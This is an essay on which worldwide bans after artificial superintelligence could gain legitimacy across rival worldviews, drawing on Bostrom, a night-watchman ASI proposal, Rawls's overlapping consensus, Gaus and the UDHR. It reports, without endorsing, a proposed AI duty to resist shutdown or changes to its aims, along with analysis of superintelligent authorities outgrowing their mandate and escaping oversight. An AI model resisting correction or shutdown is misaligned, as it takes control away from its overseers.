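# Which global prohibitions after advanced AI could be accepted across rival value systems

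## A short list of global bans after advanced AI, and what would make it legitimate

A prohibition list is a set of acts that one worldwide authority would forbid everywhere, leaving all other matters to states, communities and individuals. Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence want such a list in place around the time someone builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. A global enforcer is the body or AI system that would enforce the list and do little else. Typical candidates for prohibition are invading other countries, releasing engineered plagues and building a rival superintelligence. People of every religion, culture and moral theory would live under the same list and nobody could move away from it, so it matters a good deal which bans they could each accept for their own reasons and which they would keep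 disputing.

### Why a world authority, and why a small one

The case for a global enforcer starts from the chance that technology will let small groups carry out mass killings. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass. A ban on physics research would fail because someone would leak or rediscover the method. After the first cities had been destroyed, governments would end up confiscating glass and raiding homes.

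Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting illegally, no reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

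If it is true, the remedy is far more preventive policing and global governance, which carries its own danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that better surveillance could catch bioterrorists and coup plotters. But AI could also keep a regime in place, because a regime could make the loyalty of AI supporters permanent much more easily than that of human supporters, who waver. A global government with no rival states might keep its constitution for an extremely long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues more generally that a dominant institution with abundant AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across the board) could preserve one set of values indefinitely, an outcome that writers in this field call lock-in.

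In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that lock-in would happen. They say the argument for it depends on an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and that none has ever existed. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to prevent one, and Goldstein and Salib see no reason why the many parties in a liberal system would agree to create it. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that the world will drift into lock-in, but a weaker answer to fears about a global enforcer, because people who want one propose to build that dominance on purpose.

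Keeping the list short is meant to provide protection without lock-in, by giving the authority enough power to stop a catastrophe but few decisions to make. The authority need not be a machine. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a single-purpose treaty that would cap the scale of AI training, track AI chips and prohibit research that leads towards ASI. The paper acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

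### The singleton

The general concept comes from *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), which defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify, and so could a moral code if it spread everywhere and enforced itself.

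A singleton can contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. Bostrom adds that a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, acting only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security. This roughly describes a minimal global enforcer. But Bostrom defines a singleton by what it is able to do, so even a minimal enforcer would have the power to tax everyone and redraw every border. It therefore matters a great deal why it would refrain from using that power, and whether anyone could force it to refrain.

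The gains he lists include an end to arms races and to a wasteful scramble for space. The drawback is that one failure could affect everyone. When one state among many goes bad, rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and foreign ideas and examples help to reform it. Nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it in these ways, and with good enough surveillance it might remain stable forever.

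### The night-watchman proposal

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* turns this outline into a list of duties. An AI alignment researcher, who works on making AI systems pursue their makers' intended goals, wrote it at the end of a week's visit to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force and does nothing more. The proposal applies that idea to nations. The researcher thinks it fits best in a world where the United States and China are racing towards ASI, the final stretch takes a year or two, and developers have basically learned to make AI trustworthy. Several commenters objected to the last assumption.

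The system would have seven duties:

- It keeps the peace between states and prevents catastrophes such as genocide and bioterrorism, leaving one-off murders to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the system would tell Russia that the invasion was bound to fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the system would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.
- It watches the world closely enough to do this, with as little intrusion as possible.
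- It prevents competing ASIs, either by stopping the training runs or by auditing the results. It must also keep improving itself, so that the ceiling on what others may safely build keeps rising.
- It resists attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that its makers agreed in advance.
- It blocks premature claims to space. The researcher imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England hands the other great powers parts of Canada and receives the rest of the Milky Way. Nobody today should honour such a deal, because the signatories did not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving away.
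- It prevents other kinds of lock-in, such as authoritarian rule that AI enforces.
- It prevents underhanded negotiation. The United States could not tell Muslim countries to sign a deal or else see it publish drawings of Muhammad.

Peacekeeping, surveillance, the ban on rivals and self-protection are fairly close to Nozick's minimal state, but the duties on space, lock-in and negotiation go well beyond it. One commenter called such additions poison pills, arguing that most negotiating tactics use some kind of leverage and few nations would give that up.

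The researcher claims that, for some version of the proposal, no powerful actor would want to stop the night watchman from existing. The claim is bold because it covers every major power, though it is modest in requiring only that one suitable version exist. The researcher draws an analogy with the US Constitution. The American states disagreed about the slave trade and representation, but union was so strongly in their common interest that many different compromises were better than no union. Peace in a dangerous period would be a similarly strong common interest. The powers would first sign a written statement of the system's duties. They would then use very strong transparency to check that the builders had trained the system on that statement and had not hidden a backdoor in the system. The researcher hopes for a process perhaps half as good as this.

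A bargain among powerful parties can depend on leaving out the people with the most to lose. In the proposal, the researcher allows that China might join only if the list made an exception for an invasion of Taiwan, and finds this sad but perhaps necessary. The analogy to the slave trade compromise is uncomfortable for the same reason, because enslaved people had no say in it.

Disputes would also arise that the drafters had not foreseen. To settle them, the researcher suggests something like a court of humans, AIs, or humans with AI help. Alternatively, the makers could instruct the system to simulate a chosen panel and adopt whatever it would agree on, or to follow the likely outcome of a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their power. One commenter asks what happens if China sends police officers to Taiwan to make arrests, or if an ethnic group tries to secede from a state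 that is committing genocide against it. A bargain weighted by power would give that group almost nothing.

Amending the duties or retiring the system would require a consensus of the world's major powers. The researcher argues that the text should not name the United States or China, because they may not be important in 10 or 100 years. Someone would then have to decide who counts as a major power. Requiring consensus also gives each major power a veto, so a mistake in the original list could remain for as long as one of them benefits from it.

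The first comment under the post raises a problem that would remain even if the drafters dropped every duty except peacekeeping. A party's BATNA, its best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is what it gets if talks fail, and so the least it will accept. War is the last resort behind today's geopolitics. If the night watchman bans war, some other last resort takes its place and shapes every later bargain. On Earth it could be present property rights without war. Even a ban on war, which looks uncontroversial, would therefore move bargaining power from states with strong armies to states with valuable possessions. Space has no such property rights, so the drafters would have to invent a default, and equal shares, first come first served and "nobody takes anything until all agree" would each favour different states. A power that expects to do worse under the chosen default than with no night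 watchman has a reason to refuse. The commenter grants that large enough gains from trade might still produce a deal, but the deal would settle up front some of the hard questions that the proposal is meant to leave for later.

### Viatopia

The night watchman is meant as a transition, and viatopia is a related idea about what it should lead to. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) defines viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that would look like. He compares humanity to a teenager who has no career in mind but can still see that a good education keeps options open. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks an ideal end state and has a bad record, and with "protopianism", which fixes urgent problems one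 at a time and gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together.

Forethought's version of the essay defines a viatopia in a footnote as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. Such a society would have things that are useful whatever it aims at, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures open and help people reflect on their values. A list of prohibitions could provide some of this, mainly the low risk and the open futures, but no ban can make people deliberate well.

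Goldstein and Salib distrust the 50% threshold. They imagine a small, well-meaning group that could seize power with a 20% chance of success and, if it succeeded, reach 50% of the maximum value. Liberal institutions would reach 45% for certain. The coup has an expected value of only 10%, but it offers the only chance of a formal viatopia, and Goldstein and Salib are unsure which option a viatopian should choose. The problem arises only for someone who tries to maximise the chance of reaching the threshold, which MacAskill's essay does not recommend. His footnotes also leave open the possibility that a future cannot be near-best if a dictator brought it about.

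Their other complaint concerns the "long reflection", a safe period proposed by MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord in which humanity works out what it values before it does anything irreversible. Viatopia could take that form. At 3% growth a year, the economy would be more than 360 times larger after 200 years. To keep the world stable enough for two centuries of reflection, an authority might have to ban space settlement, AI development or growth itself, and the list of bans would no longer be short. MacAskill's essay partly answers this by suggesting that, with superintelligent help, the reflection might not take long in calendar time.

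*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of such proposals, observes that people agree more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing. That favours lists of bans over lists of goals. The survey also identifies a difficulty for any scheme that lets communities live by their own rules. For people to be free to leave a community, some authority must be able to overrule a community that tries to keep them, and nobody can leave that authority's jurisdiction.

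### Two senses of legitimacy

An authority is legitimate in the descriptive sense if the people it rules accept it as rightful, and in the normative sense if it deserves that acceptance. Authorities often have one kind of legitimacy without the other, as when a tyrant is popular or a fair court is hated.

A gap between the two need not last if people can remove the institution. Citizens who conclude that a government does not deserve their support can vote it out, so an error leads to a few bad years. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines whether anything similar would hold for a superintelligent authority with a narrow mandate. It assumes a favourable case in which the system at least tries to do its job and a constitution confines it to a specified domain. Human institutions may suspend or dissolve the system and, unlike with the night watchman, must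 reauthorise it periodically.

Rost still finds structural failures on four of his six tests. A formal right of override does little if the humans who hold it cannot tell when to use it or cannot enforce it. Legislators can control a central bank because they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint a new one. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. When a system is far more capable than its overseers, every check depends on the same ability to judge its performance, so all of them weaken together. The system's mandate would also tend to grow. Legislatures would give it more tasks because it had done well with the first ones, it would exceed its powers in a crisis and get approval afterwards, and the boundaries of its domain would be unclear from the start.

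So acceptance alone is not enough to make an enforcer legitimate if nobody can easily remove it. People might accept it because they cannot evaluate it, or because it has shaped the measures they use to evaluate it, and they would have no later chance to correct the mistake. Governing well is not enough either. Rost draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer that someone has the right to be the boss because they are an expert. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) extends the point to an AI that could foresee every consequence of its actions, since it would still face people who reasonably disagree about values.

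Legitimacy also matters in practice because an enforcer that people reject has to rely on more surveillance and force, and some of its opponents will act before it exists. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government, and that countries outside it might then steal the model, cut corners on safety in their own projects or launch military strikes. It recommends credible promises to respect those countries' sovereignty, and an openly interim arrangement that the members must renegotiate after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat once did. A renewal date tests whether the members still accept the arrangement, provided they can still refuse when the date comes.

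Rost suggests that an authority whose reasoning people cannot follow should act only where they can judge its results. This affects which bans belong on the list, since anyone can see whether an invasion took place, but hardly anyone could check a ruling that some bargaining tactic was underhanded.

### Permissive and restrictive value systems

A contested ban is a proposed prohibition that adherents of some major value systems want and adherents of others reject. A ban on drawings of Muhammad, the case from the night-watchman proposal, is one example. A value system is restrictive about making such drawings if its adherents want the act forbidden to everyone, and permissive if they want it allowed. Someone who would never make such a drawing, but who wants no world authority to punish those who do, is permissive. The labels apply to one act at a time, so the same person can be permissive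 about drawings and restrictive about torture.

The night watchman would stop a government from using the drawings as a threat but would have no rule about the drawings themselves. That omission wholly favors the permissive side, so a short list of bans is not automatically neutral. Adding the ban would instead bind people who see nothing wrong in the act. No ratification procedure can remove that conflict. A proposed ban stops being contested when people on both sides come to endorse it for their own moral reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus.

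## How people with different worldviews can accept the same rule

John Rawls developed the idea of an overlapping consensus for a single democratic country whose citizens disagree about God and the good life but must live under the same laws. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) treats this disagreement as permanent, because people who may think and speak freely reach different conclusions, and a government could bring them all to one comprehensive doctrine only by oppression. A comprehensive doctrine is a religious or secular worldview that covers much of what matters in life, such as Catholicism, utilitarianism or Immanuel Kant's liberalism.

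Rawls later called this condition reasonable pluralism, because much of the disagreement comes from how hard the questions are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *John Rawls*, his "reasonable" citizens accept that conscientious people with different life experiences will answer the deepest questions differently. They are therefore unwilling to impose their answers by law on others who are equally willing to look for common terms.

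If no worldview can serve as the basis of the law, Rawls proposes using a political conception of justice, a set of moral principles that covers only a society's main institutions. It draws on ideas already familiar in public life, such as the idea that citizens are free and equal, and does not rely on any comprehensive doctrine. Rawls calls it freestanding, so people can make it part of many different worldviews.

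In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls warns against surveying existing doctrines and drafting a compromise between them, which he calls being political in the wrong way. He argues that drafters should first work out what is fair to free and equal people, and then check whether people who hold different doctrines can endorse it. The night-watchman proposal reverses this order, since its list would come from a bargain between major powers.

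In Rawls's example, three people support the same constitution for different moral reasons. A religious believer endorses it because her faith teaches toleration. A follower of Kant or John Stuart Mill derives it from a general moral theory. The third person has no general theory but thinks the political values at stake normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

Agreeing on principles does little good if people cannot agree on when someone has broken them. Rawls therefore adds the idea of public reason, which holds that officials should justify their decisions on fundamental political questions by values and standards of evidence that all citizens can share, such as common sense and uncontroversial science. Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, applies this to judges, legislators, executives and candidates for office, and asks voters to think as if they were legislators. A judge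 should not base a ruling on Leviticus, though a preacher may still argue from it. The duty is moral, not legal. A global ban on engineered pandemics would need a similar agreement about evidence, because somebody would have to decide whether a laboratory was developing a vaccine or preparing an attack.

### From a truce to a consensus

In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, they did so to avoid endless civil war. Rawls calls this kind of arrangement a modus vivendi and compares it to a treaty between two hostile states. Each state keeps the treaty as long as it would gain nothing by breaking it, but is ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change.

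Rawls later added a middle stage, constitutional consensus, which he describes in *Political Liberalism*. People at this stage accept some constitutional principles as binding, mainly those that keep political rivalry peaceful, such as the right to vote and freedom of political speech. They no longer try to renegotiate these rules whenever they gain power. But they share no deeper idea of society that would explain the rules, and the rules leave many basic rights and most questions of economic justice open.

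Rawls thinks that ordinary politics can deepen and widen this agreement. To win a majority, parties need arguments that people outside their own group can accept. Judges and legislators also face disputes that procedures alone do not settle. As citizens work through these disputes, they gradually develop shared ideas of justice, and an overlapping consensus can form around those ideas.

A believer may accept a shared rule because most people's worldviews are fairly loose. Rawls observes that people seldom work out whether the constitution follows from their religion, merely fits with it or contradicts it. They live under the constitution, see the good it does and become attached to it. If they later notice a contradiction, they may well revise the doctrine and keep the constitution. The Catholic Church, for example, came to endorse a liberal right for its own reasons. In 1965 the Second Vatican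 Council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom, and grounded that right in human dignity as known through revelation and reason.

Rawls distinguishes an overlapping consensus from a truce by asking what a group would do if it became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics or Protestants would have ended toleration. A group that had reached only a constitutional consensus would probably keep holding elections, but it would have no settled commitment on the rights that democratic procedures leave open. A group in an overlapping consensus would keep supporting the whole political conception, because its reasons for supporting it never depended on the group being weak. This is partly true by definition, since Rawls counts only support of that kind as an overlapping consensus. His empirical claim is that people can come to support a constitution in that way, and he backs it with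 a plausible psychological account and some European history.

He also admits that utilitarianism may not fit, because he cannot rule out that suppressing some people's liberties would sometimes be the best way to maximise total or average welfare. Utilitarians could likewise stop supporting a ban if they concluded that it no longer maximised welfare.

Rawls's path is harder to follow for a prohibition list, partly because there may be too little time. He expects the change to take generations, and in the Catholic case about four centuries passed between the French wars of religion and the Second Vatican Council. People drafting a list shortly before superintelligence arrives might have a few years.

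The other is the enforcer itself. Among ordinary states, a truce breaks down when power shifts, and advanced AI could shift power very quickly. But a strong enough global enforcer would hold every party to the list however power shifted between them, so a mere truce could last indefinitely. Rawls would not count this as success, because he thinks only stability that rests on citizens' own sense of justice, rather than on penalties, belongs in an account of legitimacy. If nobody could resist the enforcer, the absence of rebellion would be very weak evidence that people accepted the list.

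### Decent peoples and a short list of rights

Rawls extended his theory to international relations in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He opposed a world state because, like Kant, he thought it would either be a despotism or suffer constant civil conflict as regions tried to break away. He would presumably have objected to a global enforcer for the same reason, at least one with the powers of a state. But his account of which rules different societies could share does not depend on such an enforcer.

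The parties in this theory are "peoples", meaning whole societies with a common government and a shared sense of justice. Rawls imagines their representatives choosing principles without knowing the size of their own people's territory or population, or how powerful their people is. He thinks they would choose eight principles, including keeping treaties, going to war only in self-defence, staying out of each other's affairs except over grave human rights violations, and helping societies whose conditions prevent decent government.

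Some of these peoples are liberal democracies, and others are what Rawls calls decent. A decent people has no aggressive aims and protects basic human rights. Its judges and officials sincerely believe that the law serves a common good, and its government consults representatives of every group and answers their objections. It does not have to hold democratic elections. Rawls imagines a country called Kazanistan, where only Muslims may hold the highest offices, but people of other religions worship without fear, and dissent has led to reforms in women's rights.

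Rawls thinks such a society could accept a short list of human rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the list includes subsistence, security, personal property, formal equality before the law, freedom from slavery, protection of ethnic groups from genocide and some liberty of conscience. It omits the right to vote and allows a state to give one religion privileges. Rawls argues that any real social cooperation requires at least these rights, since a society without them runs on commands backed by force. People can accept the list without believing that humans are equal in the eyes of God or have a special capacity for reason.

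In Rawls's international theory, human rights work much like a list of prohibitions. A government that respects them is immune from coercive intervention, and one that violates them may face sanctions or even military force. Herr (2022), in *Overlapping Consensus View of Human Rights*, argues that an overlapping consensus on human rights is the view most consistent with Rawls's theory, and that decent non-liberal peoples are reasonable parties to it.

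Rawls never claimed that a country like Kazanistan exists. He also defined a decent people partly by its respect for human rights, so decent peoples accept those rights by definition. His argument gives good reason to think that a society can reject liberal democracy and still consistently accept his short list of human rights. It doesn't establish how many actual governments and populations do so, a question that arises directly in later attempts to write down a minimal morality.

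### Gaus's test

The philosopher Gerald Gaus thought that Rawls and his followers expected too much agreement. *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order* (Gaus 2018) divides a moral outlook into six elements, including its values, its categories for describing the world and its predictions about each option's effects. If there were ten reasonable positions on each element and people could combine them freely, there would be a million reasonable outlooks, and 100,000 even among people with identical values. In the abortion dispute, for example, one side believes in beings with souls and the other does not, so agreeing on values would not end the dispute.

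Gaus looks for particular rules that everyone can accept, with each person judging by everything they believe. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) he calls a rule eligible only if every party, by their own standards, prefers it to having no rule on the matter.

Gaus explains the choice with two people, Alf and Betty, who think different rules are just. If each would rather follow their own rule whatever the other does, they will go their separate ways, and each will regard the other as a wrongdoer. Suppose instead that each would most like both of them to follow his or her own rule, but would rather both follow the other's rule than each follow a different one. Either rule could then become their common rule. Gaus calls this situation the Reconciliation Game. Whether two people are in it depends on how much they value having a common rule and how bad each thinks the other's rule is.

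The table shows the eligibility test applied to two bans. A digital person is a mind that runs on a computer and has, or is treated as having, the standing of a person.

| Worldview | Ban on releasing an engineered pandemic | Ban on creating digital persons |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic who believes that God creates each soul | Prefers the ban, because killing the innocent is always wrong | Prefers the ban, because making persons is not a human role |
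| Utilitarian who counts digital happiness in full | Prefers the ban, because a pandemic would destroy a vast amount of welfare | Prefers no rule, because the ban would prevent a vast number of happy lives |
| Libertarian who forbids only violations of rights | Prefers the ban, because a release violates the victims' rights | Prefers no rule, because creating a mind violates nobody's rights |
| Buddhist whose main aim is to reduce suffering | Prefers the ban, because a pandemic causes mass suffering | Prefers the ban, because new minds might suffer in huge numbers |
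| Result | Eligible | Not eligible |

These cases are simplified, since real Catholics, utilitarians, libertarians and Buddhists disagree among themselves. The pandemic ban passes because all four people prefer it to no rule, even though their reasons have little in common. The ban on digital persons fails because the utilitarian and the libertarian would rather have no rule, and an objection from either one would have been enough to defeat it.

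A rule protecting everyone's right to create digital persons would also fail, because the Catholic and the Buddhist would rather have no rule. The test therefore results in no rule, which favours the permissive side, here the utilitarian and the libertarian. A narrower rule might pass, since all four could probably agree that a ban on creating digital persons in order to torture them is better than no rule.

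The pandemic ban also passes only because of who is included in the table. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier tried to spread anthrax. A test that requires unanimity and doesn't limit who takes part would let the sect's leaders veto a ban meant to stop people like them.

Gaus accepts that no theory can accommodate unlimited diversity. He points out that every social contract theory fixes in advance who the parties are, what they disagree about, how much they want to agree and what happens if they fail. He tries to leave more of this to the parties, who would look for others willing to share a rule with them. The result would be a few rules that everyone shares and many that hold only within smaller networks. This is close to what supporters of a prohibition list want, but it does not solve the problem with Aum Shinrikyo, because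 a pandemic would spread beyond the network of people who had consented to the risk.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the best-known attempt to get people with rival worldviews to accept one text. Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the United Nations commission that drafted it. Its members included Peng Chun Chang, a Chinese diplomat who drew on Confucian thought; Charles Malik, a Lebanese Christian philosopher; and René Cassin, a French jurist.

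Chang repeatedly urged the delegates to keep metaphysics out of the text. In Article 1 they wrote that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights, and are endowed with reason and conscience. They removed a phrase that attributed this endowment to nature, and Brazil withdrew a proposal to add that human beings were created in the image of God, so readers could attribute the endowment to God, to nature or to neither.

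On 10 December 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to 0, with 8 abstentions. The Soviet Union and five other communist states abstained, complaining among other things that the text did too little against fascism and infringed on state sovereignty. South Africa, which was starting to build apartheid, also abstained, as did Saudi Arabia, whose delegate objected to the right to change one's religion. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended the same right by appealing to the Quran. People who shared a scripture disagreed about this right, so it would be a mistake to treat a religion as having a single position.

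The vote is weaker evidence of worldwide acceptance than it appears from the count. Governments cast the votes, and much of Africa and Asia had no delegates because it was still under colonial rule. The Declaration was also not legally binding, and a government gives up far less by voting for a text that nobody will enforce than by accepting a ban that a world authority will enforce.

In 1947 UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, asked thinkers from several traditions about the basis of human rights. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain wrote the introduction to the volume of replies. In it he described a meeting at which someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they agreed about the rights on condition that nobody asked them why. People now associate this story with the Universal Declaration of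 Human Rights.

Maritain thought this kind of practical agreement was possible and valuable, but he expected the arguments to start again once people had to rank the rights and decide how one should limit another. A pandemic ban could run into the same problem. Some people might support it because murder is wrong, and others because civilisation might collapse. Both groups would agree about terrorists, but they may disagree about a well-meant experiment with a small chance of releasing a new virus, because the experimenter intends no harm but the risk to civilisation is real.

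The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor took up the idea in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999). He hopes that people from different civilisations can agree on the same norms of conduct, with each group justifying them from its own deepest beliefs. Taylor separates the norms from these justifications and from their legal form. Western lawyers usually express a norm as a right that an individual owns and can claim in court, but people might accept the norm and prefer another form. He gives the example of reforming Buddhists in Thailand, who supported democracy and human rights because they were committed to non-violence and believed that each person is responsible for their own enlightenment.

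Taylor expected people to agree on norms first and understand each other later, but he did not think they could avoid asking why forever. If each side kept regarding the other's reasons as ridiculous or inferior, he thought, contempt would gradually weaken their will to agree.

### Critics of the consensus

Many critics have complained that Rawls gets his consensus by definition. He calls a doctrine "reasonable" only if it accepts constitutional democracy, so the consensus excludes anyone who rejects the basic terms. Rawls acknowledges this, writing that political liberalism "does not engage" people who see politics as a struggle to win the world for the whole truth.

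Rawls would reply that the exclusion is narrower than it sounds. He thinks Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council, and much of Protestantism, Judaism and Islam, can support constitutional democracy, and he excepts only fundamentalism. The label also concerns what people would force on others. In *Justice as Fairness* he calls it unreasonable to use state power to enforce the medieval teaching that there is no salvation outside the Church, and adds that one can say so without calling the teaching false.

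This answer is good when the dissenter wants to persecute heretics or release a plague, but less convincing when the dissenter is a peaceful monarchist. Any worldwide list of prohibitions has to exclude somebody from the agreement, as Aum Shinrikyo shows, though its standard for inclusion can be less demanding than the one in Rawls's domestic theory. Something like his standard of decency would include the monarchist and still exclude a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

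The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a different objection in a 1995 exchange with Rawls. He distinguished whether people agree to a principle (acceptance) from whether they have good reason to (acceptability). Habermas argued that if an overlapping consensus only shows that a conception of justice will be stable, it is evidence of acceptance but does not justify the conception. He wanted the justification to depend more on citizens' own public argument.

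Rawls replied that justification happens in steps. Drafters first defend the conception using political values alone, then each citizen works out whether it also holds up within their own worldview, and finally citizens can see that others with different worldviews have done the same. The consensus he cares about therefore consists of reasoned endorsements, which an opinion poll would not establish. The reply is fair, but Habermas's distinction between acceptance and acceptability still matters for a global list. If everyone accepted a set of bans because persuasive AI systems had talked them into it, whether the bans were acceptable would still be an open question.

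The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) that every consensus rests on power and excludes someone, and that calling the excluded people unreasonable disguises a political decision as a moral one. She thinks conflicts shut out of normal politics come back in more dangerous forms. She would rather keep them in the open, between adversaries who fight over what liberty and equality mean but respect each other's right to fight. Her criticism does apply to Rawls, who says that a liberal view takes the most divisive issues off the political agenda.

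Rawls can answer that public reason restricts only a small part of public life and leaves churches, universities and the media free to argue from any doctrine. The political opponents Mouffe calls adversaries also need some shared rules, or they would become enemies who try to destroy each other. A ban on releasing plagues belongs among those rules, so her argument has little force against it. It has more force against a ban on digital persons, which would settle an ongoing dispute by law and leave the losers no legitimate way to continue it. The states that abstained in 1948 could at least put their disagreement on record.

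### Applying the idea to AI

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, applies this body of theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse from different moral standpoints, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. Even someone who found the true theory would be unlikely to convince everyone else by evidence and reason. Building it into a powerful technology would then impose one group's values on other people, and could end in domination.

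Human rights are one candidate for rules that people with different worldviews can accept. Gabriel notes that some people support them because they think life is sacred, others because they see a contract between state and citizen, and others because rights have a good record of reducing harm. Scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Gabriel also sees a trade-off between support and guidance. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but give little guidance on what an AI should aim for, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have much less support. This trade-off favours a prohibition list, which only needs to identify what nobody may do.

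He also considers which principles people would choose for AI if they did not know their own moral beliefs or position in society. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want opportunities for human control.

Gabriel is cautious about claims that a consensus on AI already exists. He cites a comparison of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including transparency, fairness and avoiding harm. But interpretations of the principles differed between documents. Two groups can both demand fairness while one means unbiased procedures and the other an equal share of the benefits. Private industry produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

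He concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature". The search for principles would have to include many cultures, and the principles would have to give concrete guidance in a range of situations. People would also have to keep endorsing them after seeing them in practice, and a vote taken before the system exists could not establish that they would.

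## Attempts to state a minimal morality for everyone

Philosophers and religious leaders have several times tried to write down a minimal morality, a small set of moral rules that all or nearly all human traditions share. The best-known attempts all restrict killing, and most also forbid deceit. They differ mainly in how they derived the rules, and this determines how one can answer somebody who rejects a rule.

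### Rules that people need

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart starts from the fact that most people want to go on living. He does not claim that survival is the purpose of human life. He only asks which rules a society needs if its members are to survive, given five obvious facts:

- People can easily injure and kill each other, so they need rules against violence.
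- They are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, so nobody can dominate the rest for long without help. Everyone therefore has a reason to accept restraint in return for restraint.
- They are neither angels nor devils. Angels would not need rules against harm, and devils would not keep them.
- Food, clothing and shelter are scarce, so people need some form of property. They also need to trade and work together, which is only possible if promises are binding.
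- Many people are short-sighted or weak-willed, so a society needs organised punishment to stop them from exploiting those who obey.

Hart calls the resulting rules the minimum content of natural law. A Catholic and an atheist can both accept his argument, because it relies only on the wish to live and on facts that hardly anyone disputes.

Hart acknowledges that these facts could change. If humans, like some animals, had shells that protected them from almost any attack by their own kind, an obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear. If some people were vastly more powerful than others, he thinks, the weak would have to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get. This is a serious problem for using his argument to justify a global enforcer. Whoever controlled the enforcer would have little to fear from others, and so would lack the reason for restraint that Hart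 gives ordinary people.

The argument also does not guarantee protection for everyone. Hart grants that a society can survive while protecting only some of its members, as slave-owning societies did.

The philosopher Bernard Gert starts from harms instead of survival. He thinks every rational person wants to avoid death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure, unless they have a reason not to. He derives ten rules from these harms, as Stratton-Lake (2005) explains in a review of Gert's *Common Morality*. Five forbid causing the harms directly. The others forbid deceiving, cheating, breaking promises, disobeying the law and neglecting one's duty, all of which make harm more likely.

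Gert (2011), in *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory*, argues that rational people would all propose this system if they wanted to agree and relied only on beliefs that every rational person shares. The rules have exceptions, and Gert gives a procedure for finding them. For example, someone who wants to lie to spare a friend's feelings should first describe the case using only its morally relevant features, such as what harm the lie would prevent and whether there is an emergency. They should then ask whether they would be willing for everyone to know that lying is allowed in all such cases. People may still answer differently because they disagree about how much trust would be lost.

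Limiting the argument to universally shared beliefs excludes every claim that depends on a particular religion. Gert says that no religion has authority over the content of common morality. He also holds that an act needs no justification unless it breaks one of the rules. A Muslim could accept all ten rules and still object that they don't forbid drawings of Muhammad. Gert's method permits any act that is wrong only according to a particular faith, which is the outcome permissive value systems favor.

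### Rules that people already recognise

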